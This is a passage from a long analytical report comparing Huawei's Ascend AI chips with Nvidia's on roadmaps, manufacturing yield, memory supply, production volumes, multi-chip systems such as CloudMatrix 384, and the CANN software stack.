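The ratios have also moved in different directions. The 950DT trails the B300 by a factor of 2 in bandwidth, while the 910C trailed the B200 by 2.5. In arithmetic, the 950DT trails the B300 by a factor of 4.5 at FP8 and 6.75 at FP4. The FP4 gap is larger because Nvidia made the B300 50% faster than the B200 at FP4 but no faster at FP8. The 950DT trails Rubin by a factor of 5.5 in bandwidth and 17.5 in FP4 arithmetic. Which of these two Nvidia chips is used for the comparison matters a great deal, because Nvidia had planned Rubin for the same months as Huawei had planned the 950DT.

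### Two comparisons of the roadmaps

McGuire and Epoch AI both compared the two companies' published plans, and both concluded that the gap would widen.

McGuire compared the best chip that each company had sold, or said it would sell, in the first half of each year from 2023 to 2029, by TPP and separately by memory bandwidth. He found that the best American chips had about five times the TPP of Huawei's best at the end of 2025, and he expected them to have 17 times as much by the second half of 2027. He also expected Huawei to have nothing better than the H200 until the Ascend 960, which the roadmap then placed at the end of 2027. McGuire was arguing against Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, and a large American lead supported his case, but he used the companies' own figures.

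McGuire's ratio of five depends on how TPP treats low-precision number formats. With the specifications in the table, the B300 scores 4.3 times as high as the 910C, fairly close to his result. But the B300's score is based on its speed at FP4, while the 910C's is based on its speed at 16 bits. The B300 would be only about three times as fast for a model that needs 16 bits, but 17 times as fast for one that runs well at FP4, because the 910C cannot take advantage of the shorter format. McGuire acknowledged part of this problem and thought that a fuller account of FP8 and FP4 would increase the American lead. That is true for inference with the newest models, but less clearly true for older programs or for parts of training that need more precision.

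Epoch AI compared the chips' peak speeds at the same precision where it could. It converted each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its FP8 speed by the H100's, but used 16-bit speeds for the 910C. It divided Rubin's FP4 speed by the 950's to get its forecast that Huawei would trail by a factor of 17.5 in 2027. McGuire's analysis starts from the same roadmaps, so its similar figure of 17 should not count as independent confirmation.

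Epoch AI forecast a three-to-four-year lag by matching chips on Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps. Huawei originally planned for the Ascend 970 to perform 8,000 trillion FP4 operations per second in late 2028. That is close to the 9,000 trillion of Nvidia's B200, which Epoch AI dates to late 2024, four years earlier. The forecast favors Huawei by assuming that it will deliver on time and keep doubling chip speed with every generation. Epoch AI also noted that the gap in real use is probably wider than the gap in specifications because Nvidia's software is more mature.

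### What Huawei changed in September 2026

Both analyses predate Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026, where the company brought forward its next AI chip, the Ascend 960. Xu had promised the chip for the last quarter of 2027, and a roadmap slide from Huawei (2026) still showed that date in April. Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, reported that it would arrive nine months early. The 960 will now have two versions, like the 950. According to 杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, the 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter ahead.

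"Ready" may not mean that customers can buy the 960. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, reported that the large systems built from the chip will go on sale in the third quarter of 2027 with air cooling and in the fourth with liquid cooling. Huawei had planned its 960 system for the fourth quarter, so customers who buy the chips in such systems would get them at most one quarter earlier than planned.

The 960DT will perform 2,000 trillion operations per second at FP8 and 4,000 trillion at FP4, twice as many as the 950 and exactly what Xu had announced a year earlier. Huawei made larger changes to the FP4 performance of its other chips. The 960PR will reach 8,000 trillion operations per second at FP4, double what Huawei had led people to expect, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

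ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) also gives new figures for the Ascend 970, due in 2028. Its planned FP4 speed rises from 8,000 trillion to 14,000 trillion operations per second, while its FP8 speed drops from 4,000 trillion to 3,600 trillion. Its memory is unchanged from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, with 288 GB of capacity and 14.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth. A new chip, the 980, is due in 2029 with twice the 970's computing speed and 38.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

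If Huawei keeps to these dates, the forecasts of a 17-fold gap in 2027 are too high. Rubin would have 8.75 times the FP4 speed of the 960DT and 4.4 times that of the 960PR. Nvidia is unlikely to bring the gap back up to 17-fold that year, because systems for its next chip, Rubin Ultra, have been delayed to 2028, according to reports cited by Epoch AI. The 4.4-fold ratio applies only to models that run in 4 bits, because the 960PR is no faster than the 960DT at FP8.

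The new plans do less to shorten the lag. The 960DT has a TPP of 16,000, almost the same as the H100's, and would arrive more than four years after it. The 970, planned for 2028, would roughly match the 2025 B300 at FP4 but still fall short of the B200 at FP8. The lag would therefore be about three years at FP4 and three to four at FP8, in line with what Epoch AI expected from the earlier plans.

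Bandwidth is again the exception. The 960DT has 9.6 terabytes per second, more than any Blackwell chip. Only Rubin is faster, so on a strict count Huawei would be less than a year behind, even though Rubin would have 2.3 times the bandwidth.

Treated as a forecast, Sacks's estimate requires Huawei to ship a chip equal to the B200 by June 2027. Under these plans, the 960DT would at least match the B200's bandwidth and memory capacity in time if customers can get it by June, but it has less than half of the B200's arithmetic speed. The 960PR comes within about 11 percent of the B200's FP4 speed, but it has less than half of the B200's FP8 speed and less than a third of its bandwidth, and it is due a few months too late.

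Huawei's record with this roadmap is short but good, since it released the 950PR in the quarter Xu had promised. The chips planned for 2028 and 2029 are less certain, and Huawei has already changed the 970 once.

### The case for a smaller gap

Some observers think the same roadmap shows that Huawei is close behind. In the investor newsletter *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, Convequity judged that the 950 would match Nvidia's Hopper generation, that the 960 would match Blackwell and that the 970 was aimed at Rubin or better. The specifications support this for the memory bandwidth of the 950 and 960. In arithmetic, however, the 950 is half as fast as a Hopper chip, and the 960DT matches Hopper, not Blackwell.

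The case for Huawei's chips is stronger when price is considered. Epoch AI assumed that the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 $40,000. At those prices, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar. For a company that mainly uses trained models to generate text, two 950DTs could be a reasonable substitute for one B300 if its software can divide the work between them.

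The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report, said that Huawei had since raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce. That would take the price from $20,000 to $32,000. A dollar would then buy 38 percent less bandwidth from Huawei than from Nvidia, and Nvidia's advantage in FP4 arithmetic per dollar would grow to a factor of 5.4. These figures are uncertain because Epoch AI had no authoritative starting price, and Nvidia's prices may have changed too. The comparison is also somewhat theoretical for Chinese companies, which cannot legally buy the B300 directly.

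Epoch AI also points out that the B300 is the wrong chip to compare with the 950PR. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a cheaper card with ordinary graphics memory, has about the same FP4 speed and bandwidth as the 950PR. Huawei can therefore match a current Nvidia product, but one in a less demanding class that Nvidia did not build to be its best AI chip.

Other Chinese designers could be ahead of Huawei. In November 2026, DIGITIMES's *News tagged Ascend* (2026) listed a report that the Tiangai 300, from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX, had outperformed the H200 on selected metrics. If that held for a broad range of work, the best Chinese chip would be about two and a half years behind, but the results came from Iluvatar itself. A better-known competitor, Cambricon, was much further behind a year earlier, when McGuire put its best chip at 80 percent of the A100's performance.

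## Manufacturing: transistor density, memory and output

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Together they will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year, because each one is weaker and Huawei makes only a quarter as many. Both problems come largely from manufacturing, which Sacks did not include in his two-year estimate.

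### Transistor density

SMIC makes logic dies for the Ascend 950 on N+3, a 7 nm process that is its densest in mass production. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's Rubin, fits about 224 million. The 950's two dies have a combined area of about 800 square millimetres, so they can hold at most about 90 billion transistors. The same area on N3P could hold about 179 billion. Real chips hold fewer because designers cannot fill a whole die at maximum density.

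Nvidia also uses more silicon in each chip. A logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, and Nvidia's Blackwell has two dies close to that limit. If Rubin's dies are about as large, Rubin has twice the area of a 950 and twice the density, so it has about four times as many transistors. Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the 950 in FP4 arithmetic. The remaining factor of about four must come from things such as circuit design, clock speed, power supply and the priority Nvidia gives to 4-bit numbers.

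SMIC cannot easily raise the transistor density of its chips because it lacks the best lithography machines. These machines use light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light and come almost exclusively from the Dutch company ASML (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Export controls keep them out of China, so SMIC has to use older machines with deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength. To draw lines finer than this light allows in one exposure, SMIC splits the pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another on the same layer. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the others, so the factory finishes fewer wafers and more of the dies on them have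 faults.

Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and it thinks SMIC cannot exceed the density of a 5 nm process until then. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20 percent denser than N+3. TSMC plans to introduce a 1.6 nm process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm process by 2029, which would keep its density at roughly twice SMIC's.

Huawei's plans for faster chips therefore depend mostly on using more silicon. When Epoch AI analysed its roadmap, Huawei planned to double performance with each of the next two generations, making the Ascend 970 of 2028 four times as fast as the 950. If N+4 provides a 20 percent gain, the 970 would need more than three times as much silicon as the 950, unless Huawei also improves the circuits or runs them faster. Huawei can make the dies larger or put more of them into one package, but a single failure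 in assembling a large package can waste all the good dies and memory in it. Nvidia will also be adding silicon, and the largest packages TSMC can make will grow from 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

### Yield and the size of a die

The yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Suppose that defects fall on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square millimetre. The probability that a die of area A has no defect is then

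yield = e^(−D × A)

where e is about 2.718. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a yield of 70 percent becomes 49 percent.

Epoch AI illustrates this with one of Huawei's Kirin phone chips, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of these chips work, there is about one defect per 384 square millimetres, and at that rate only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The table applies the same defect rate to the two Ascend dies on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, excluding incomplete dies at the edge.

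| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone chip | 137 | 516 | 70% | 361 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 177 | 35% | 62 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 106 | 18% | 19 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 88 | 12% | 11 |

The Ascend 950 and 910C each need two dies, so one wafer would yield 31 of the 950s but only nine 910Cs. The 950 has 40 percent less silicon per chip, so Huawei would get more than three times as many chips and twice as much working silicon from the same wafer.

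The 70 percent yield is an assumption, and SMIC does not publish its yields. Blablová and Rahman cite reported yields below 50 percent for SMIC's 7 nm process, compared with 90 percent for TSMC's, and say some people in the industry thought SMIC's were worse than reported. If half of the 910C's large dies worked, the formula predicts that 66 percent of the 950's smaller dies would work, producing only a third more working silicon per wafer. Manufacturers can also switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest, which makes large dies less wasteful than the formula suggests. The smaller die still looks like a sensible choice for SMIC, but it is uncertain how much Huawei gains from it.

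A poor yield does not by itself stop production, but it limits output when SMIC has no spare wafers to make up for the failed chips. Blablová and Rahman think that it also makes the chips much less profitable and that the Chinese state has to cover part of the cost.

### LogicFolding

Huawei hopes to get around SMIC's density limit by stacking logic dies. Its method, LogicFolding, divides a block of circuits between two dies and bonds the dies so that they work as one. The bond joins tiny copper pads on the two dies directly, which allows far more connections in the same area than the solder bumps in ordinary stacks. Signals can also take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the die.

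Huawei is using the method first in a Kirin phone chip in 2026. It reports that the number of transistors per square millimetre of the chip's footprint rose 54 percent, from 155 million to 238 million. It also reports 41 percent lower power use and a 13 percent higher clock speed, but a phone cannot have both at once, because Huawei measured the power saving with the chip running slower and at a lower voltage than its predecessor.

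On the roadmap Epoch AI describes, no Ascend chip will use LogicFolding until the 990 in 2030. One reason is that stacking dies lowers yield. If a factory bonds two untested dies, both have to work, so the yield of the stack is the square of the yield of a single die. This is about half for the phone chip in the example above, but between 1 and 2 percent for two 800-square-millimetre dies, before counting bonding failures. The factory could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones. But that requires a different kind of bonding machine, and Epoch thinks LogicFolding mainly depends on machines that join whole wafers.

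Heat is another obstacle, because hot dies are harder to cool when stacked. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip draws hundreds. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, so it can practise stacking with small, cool phone chips for several years before it tries large AI chips.

China is well placed to try this. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers in this way. Export controls also don't cover most of the machines needed for a two-layer stack. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, made 45 percent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27 percent in the first half of the year, though those sales cover many products besides Huawei's.

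Huawei wants to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint by 2031, which it compares to a 1.4 nm process. Two layers at the 2025 density would hold only 310 million, so Huawei will need more layers or denser ones. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic dies in its Feynman chips in 2028. Two layers made on TSMC's 1.6 nm process would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 137 million for Huawei's single-layer Ascend 970 of the same year.

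### Foreign parts in the 910C

A teardown of the 910C, the chip that came closest to supporting Sacks's estimate, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. Huawei had been barred from using TSMC since 2020, but McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for it in 2023 and 2024. Blablová and Rahman put the figure at more than two million. They say the orders officially came from another Chinese company, Sophgo, and that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and notified the authorities. TSMC maintains that it complied with all regulations.

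Three million dies are enough for 1.5 million 910Cs, or 1.2 million if one package in five fails, as Epoch AI assumes. Epoch thinks Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends of all kinds in 2025, so Huawei could have made all of them without any dies from SMIC. McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the 910C's dies. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, also wrote that the available evidence suggested the flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea (quoted in the committee's *Moolenaar*, 2025). Both men were arguing that China lagged far behind. The teardown is stronger evidence, but it cannot show what share of all 910Cs had Taiwanese dies.

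The 910C's specifications therefore show what Huawei's engineers could design with access to a Taiwanese factory and Korean memory. They are poor evidence of what China could manufacture in June 2025. This supports Sacks's choice to talk about design, but it also means that Huawei could not indefinitely keep making the chip on which the narrow gap is based.

The supply of Korean memory was limited as well. Before American controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. A 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight. Epoch estimates that Huawei made 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, which used up 7.6 million stacks if a fifth of the packages failed. At that failure rate, Huawei's remaining 2.8 million stacks would run out in 2026 after 280,000 more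 910Cs.

### Why memory is now the bottleneck

To make HBM, a manufacturer thins memory dies, stacks eight or more of them and connects them with vertical wires. One bad layer can spoil the stack. If each layer of an eight-layer stack has a 96 percent chance of success, about 70 percent of the stacks work, compared with only a quarter if the chance is 84 percent.

Those totals are close to the real gap between SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, and CXMT, its main Chinese competitor and China's largest memory maker. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) put SK Hynix's yield at around 70 percent and CXMT's at 20 to 30 percent. The figures come from two unnamed people and refer to HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory. At those yields, CXMT has to start about three times as many stacks as SK Hynix to get the same number of good ones.

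CXMT's HBM3E is also slower. One of the people told Reuters that in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation. Nvidia used HBM3 in the H100 in 2022 and has been shipping HBM3E in the H200 since 2024. CXMT is therefore more than two years behind judging by its product's name, and about four judging by performance. Samsung is already selling the next generation, HBM4.

CXMT was only beginning to produce HBM3E in the autumn of 2026. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported small-scale production, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* mentioned possible mass production in 2027. On 28 October Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months. CXMT's HBM3E will probably cost more than foreign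 equivalents, but the company is going ahead because Chinese AI chip companies cannot get enough memory. Those that buy it through unofficial channels can pay several times the normal price. Huawei and three Chinese competitors have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent.

Huawei has adapted the 950 to this shortage. The 950PR, the version for reading users' questions, probably has no HBM. Epoch AI notes that in a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch thinks it resembles LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type that CXMT can make in large numbers. Using it would let Huawei save its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which needs more bandwidth to write answers.

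Huawei calls the memory in both versions its own. The Straits Times noted that the company designs it in-house but has provided few details about its production. On 25 November 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. Epoch AI assumes that most of it comes from CXMT, a smaller amount from the Chinese company XMC and the rest from smuggling.

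### How many chips Huawei made in 2025

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The lowest came from the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler, who in June put Huawei's production capacity "at or below 200,000" chips, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, so Kessler was predicting no growth.

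| Source of the estimate | When | Ascend chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 at most |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire | During 2025 | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | During 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 |
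| IDC | Reported after the forecasts | 812,000 |

The last figure is the market research firm IDC's count of shipments, reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Epoch AI's estimate is very close, but the two may not be independent, since Epoch does not explain how it arrived at the 2025 total.

McGuire chose 800,000 as an aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimate, but it now looks like the most accurate number in his analysis. However, he assumed that all 800,000 chips would be 910Cs, while Epoch AI thinks some were the weaker 910B. His high case may therefore have the right number of chips but somewhat overstate their computing power.

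The early forecasts were probably wrong about memory supply. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could get 1.5 million logic dies in 2025 but that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit it to at most 300,000 finished chips. If Huawei had access to over ten million stockpiled HBM stacks, as Epoch AI believes, it had enough for about a million chips.

Kessler seems to have meant total supply, because he said that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China. If so, the official figure was too low by a factor of four. But he spoke of production capacity, and he may have meant only what Chinese factories could make from Chinese parts, which would exclude the TSMC dies and Korean memory. IDC's figure was for chips that reached customers, some of which Huawei could have made the year before.

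Kessler was defending the export controls when he gave his figure for Huawei's output, and a low figure supported his argument. Six months later, higher estimates were useful to the administration. A press report quoted in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) said that officials had considered Huawei's production capacity, among other things, before approving sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Early official figures for Huawei's output are therefore weak evidence, especially when officials don't explain how they reached them.

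The error matters less for the comparison with Nvidia, which sold about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, most of them far more powerful than Huawei's. McGuire calculated that even in his high case, Huawei produced about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

### Output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production from the memory that each type of chip needs. It counts a 950 as 0.51 of an H100 and a 910C as 0.79.

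| Chip | Source of memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Korean stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 |

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, mainly improved Blackwells and Rubins, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. The figure of 880,000 is 3.8 percent of that. Nvidia's total is about 26 times as large because it will make 3.9 times as many chips and its average chip will be 6.6 times as powerful.

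Epoch AI's confidence intervals allow for a Huawei share of up to 6 percent. The total of 1.5 million chips matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship, and is halfway between McGuire's two cases for 2026, one million and two million. The breakdown by type is less certain. Epoch describes its figures for smuggled memory as highly speculative, because it inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products.

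News from late 2026 casts the most doubt on the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. CXMT was only preparing limited production of HBM3E at the end of October, and Downing found no volume production of any Chinese HBM a month later. CXMT could have supplied Huawei with an older generation in the meantime, but the 950DT needs memory at least as good as HBM3. If none of those chips appeared this year, Huawei's total would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3 percent of Nvidia's. Without any 950DTs, the share would be 3.1 percent. Huawei would have buyers for the chip, since DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times.

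H100-equivalents measure theoretical arithmetic performance and leave out memory. Comparing the same 1.5 million chips by memory bandwidth raises Huawei's share of Nvidia's output to between 5 and 6 percent. Software lowers Huawei's effective share, because programs usually make better use of Nvidia's chips than of Huawei's.

The comparison also covers only Huawei and Nvidia. It leaves out other Chinese companies, AMD and the chips that Google designs for itself. Huawei accounted for about half of the 1.65 million AI chips that Chinese companies shipped in China in 2025, according to the IDC figures. Adding the other Chinese companies might therefore double the Chinese total, but it would still be a small fraction of Nvidia's.

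### What more memory would change

The stockpile is likely to run out in 2026, and Huawei will then depend on Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM and slower kinds of memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make only the 240,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's table this year. Nvidia's output of computing power would be nearly 200 times as large, because Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

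The memory gap should shrink quickly. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing a chip, so most of the 2026 increase will come too late for chips made that year. Huawei also has to share the supply with Chinese competitors, and Epoch expects it to get 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028.

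Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers. Nvidia would also get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output of computing power would be about 100 times as large. Huawei would make roughly a million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese HBM. The gap would be smaller in bandwidth, where Huawei would reach about 3 percent of Nvidia's output. These projections depend on uncertain plans, particularly for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, but Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20-fold even at the extremes of its estimates.

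Smuggling could help Huawei considerably without closing the gap. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers, its output would rise to 11 percent of Nvidia's. This would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch thinks implausible. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, fewer than Nvidia will make this year.

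Epoch AI made these estimates before Huawei brought the Ascend 960 forward in September. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that when Huawei announced the change, it also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. An earlier launch will do little to relieve that shortage. The 960DT has 288 GB of memory, as much as three 950DTs, but performs only twice as many operations per second as one. As long as HBM is the bottleneck, Huawei could get 50 percent more total computing power from the same memory by continuing to make the 950DT.

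## Linking many chips, and the software that runs them

When Sacks gave his estimate in June 2025, Huawei already had a system with more computing power, on paper, than Nvidia's best rack. The CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of Huawei's 910C chips closely enough to work on one model together. Its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic is 1.7 times that of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. A customer comparing whole systems could have concluded that Huawei was not behind at all. This is the strongest technical argument that single-chip comparisons overstate China's disadvantage.

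### Why the links matter

Large models do not fit on one chip. R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, and they take up 671 GB of memory at 8 bits each. A 910C has 128 GB, so the weights alone need at least six chips.

R1 is also a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Engineers place the experts on different chips, so in each of these layers every chip has to send its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts and get the results back before the next layer can start. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei engineers and a partner company, explains that many operators keep this traffic within a single server because the links between servers are too slow.

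Each chip in a current Nvidia rack can send 900 GB per second to the other 71, but only about 100 GB per second to chips outside the rack, according to Epoch AI. Each chip in Huawei's CloudMatrix can send about 400 GB per second to any of the other 383. Nvidia's links are therefore more than twice as fast for a job that fits on 72 chips, but Huawei's are about four times as fast for traffic that would have to leave Nvidia's rack.

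Huawei tested the system with R1 by placing the model's experts, and some copies of them, on 320 logic dies, one per die. Zuo and colleagues report that each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second, slightly more than the 1,850 that DeepSeek averaged on each of its Nvidia H800s. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so this result is much better than the earlier finding that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. However, the comparison favours Huawei, because its figure comes from a controlled test and DeepSeek's from a live service with varying demand. Each Huawei chip's output also fell to 538 tokens per second when the permitted time per token was cut from 50 to 15 milliseconds to give users faster answers.

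### The CloudMatrix beside Nvidia's rack

SemiAnalysis compared the two systems in April 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reproduces its figures.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei's figure divided by Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (thousand trillion operations per second) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
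| Memory (TB) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Arithmetic per kilowatt | 0.54 | 1.24 | 0.43 |

Each 910C is 31 percent as fast as one of the Blackwells in this rack, but Huawei uses 5.3 times as many chips, so its system is about 1.7 times as fast overall. Huawei's system uses 1.46 kilowatts per chip and Nvidia's uses 2.01. Huawei's therefore uses 72 percent as much power per chip but does 31 percent as much arithmetic, so it needs 2.3 times as much power to do the same arithmetic. Four Nvidia racks would use about as much power as one CloudMatrix and do 2.4 times as much arithmetic.

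Huawei's lead also depends on the number format. The 910C gains no speed from FP8 or FP4, but it can process 8-bit integers at about 1,500 trillion operations per second, judging by the efficiency figures in Huawei's paper, or about 580 thousand trillion for the whole CloudMatrix. Nvidia's rack is four times as fast at FP4 as at 16 bits, reaching about 720 thousand trillion. For a model that runs well in 4 bits, it is therefore about a quarter faster than the CloudMatrix.

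### Power is cheap in China, but chips are scarce

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the original SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), argues that the extra power hardly matters in China, which since 2011 has added generating capacity equal to the entire US grid's. Electricity prices support this argument. At $56 per megawatt-hour, which Tom's Hardware gives as the price in some Chinese regions, a CloudMatrix running all year would cost about $156,000 more in electricity than Nvidia racks with the same total arithmetic throughput. That is about $400 per chip, a small fraction of an AI chip's price.

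Newer Huawei chips may use less energy than older ones for the same work. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's B300 when running a trained model, and that the older 910C uses about three times as much as the 950DT. These estimates come from simulating the hardware rather than testing it.

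Reliability is a more serious concern. The CloudMatrix contains 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, while Nvidia connects the chips in its rack with copper. In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar optical system with 256 H100s but never put it into production, because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable, according to Patel and colleagues. Huawei did put its system into production, and said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

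The argument's main weakness is that linking chips does not produce more of them. If each of those 1,000 systems has 384 chips, they contain 384,000 910Cs, almost half of all the Ascends Huawei made in 2025. They can do as much 16-bit arithmetic as 120,000 Blackwells, which Nvidia makes in a little over a week. A Chinese company with a CloudMatrix may be well equipped for a particular job, but China can build far fewer such systems than the United States.

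### The 8,192-chip SuperPoD

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can link up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and eight groups make up the full system. All the chips in a CloudMatrix can transmit at full speed at the same time, but Epoch AI says Huawei cannot maintain this with 8,192 chips. Messages between distant chips have to pass through shared connections, which can become congested. Huawei's advertised link speed works out to about 1 TB per second in each direction. This is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

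Huawei first displayed the SuperPoD in public in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*). The machine on display had 1,024 chips (陶, 2026, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*), as did the one Huawei prepared for a conference in October (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks*). Huawei said in September that Ascend 950 systems had entered commercial use, but TechNode's report does not give their size. There is no clear evidence that Huawei had delivered a full 8,192-chip system by early December. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make roughly 320,000 950DTs this year, enough for only 39 full SuperPoDs.

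Nvidia's chips are also improving so quickly that Huawei has to link many more chips than before to keep up. In 2025 Huawei's system used five times as many chips as Nvidia's and was faster in 16-bit arithmetic. In 2026 the 1,024-chip version of the SuperPoD would have 14 times as many chips as a rack of 72 Rubins but would be slower at FP4, with about 2 million trillion operations per second compared with the rack's 2.5 million trillion. The full SuperPoD would have 6.5 times the rack's FP4 speed, but would need 114 times as many chips.

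For the Ascend 960, Huawei has presented a 4,096-chip system with optical parts mounted close to the chips. It says 5,500 of these parts replace 40,000 conventional optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. This could make large systems more practical, though it would not reduce the number of AI chips they need.

### What CUDA and CANN do

Programmers usually describe an AI model in a framework such as PyTorch, and another layer of software turns the description into instructions for the chip. This layer is CUDA for Nvidia's chips and CANN for Huawei's. According to Zuo and colleagues, CANN has a driver that controls the chip, a runtime that manages memory and schedules the work, and libraries of ready-made programs for common operations such as multiplying tables of numbers. It also has a compiler that merges neighbouring steps of a model, so that the chip does not have to write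 a result to memory and immediately read it back.

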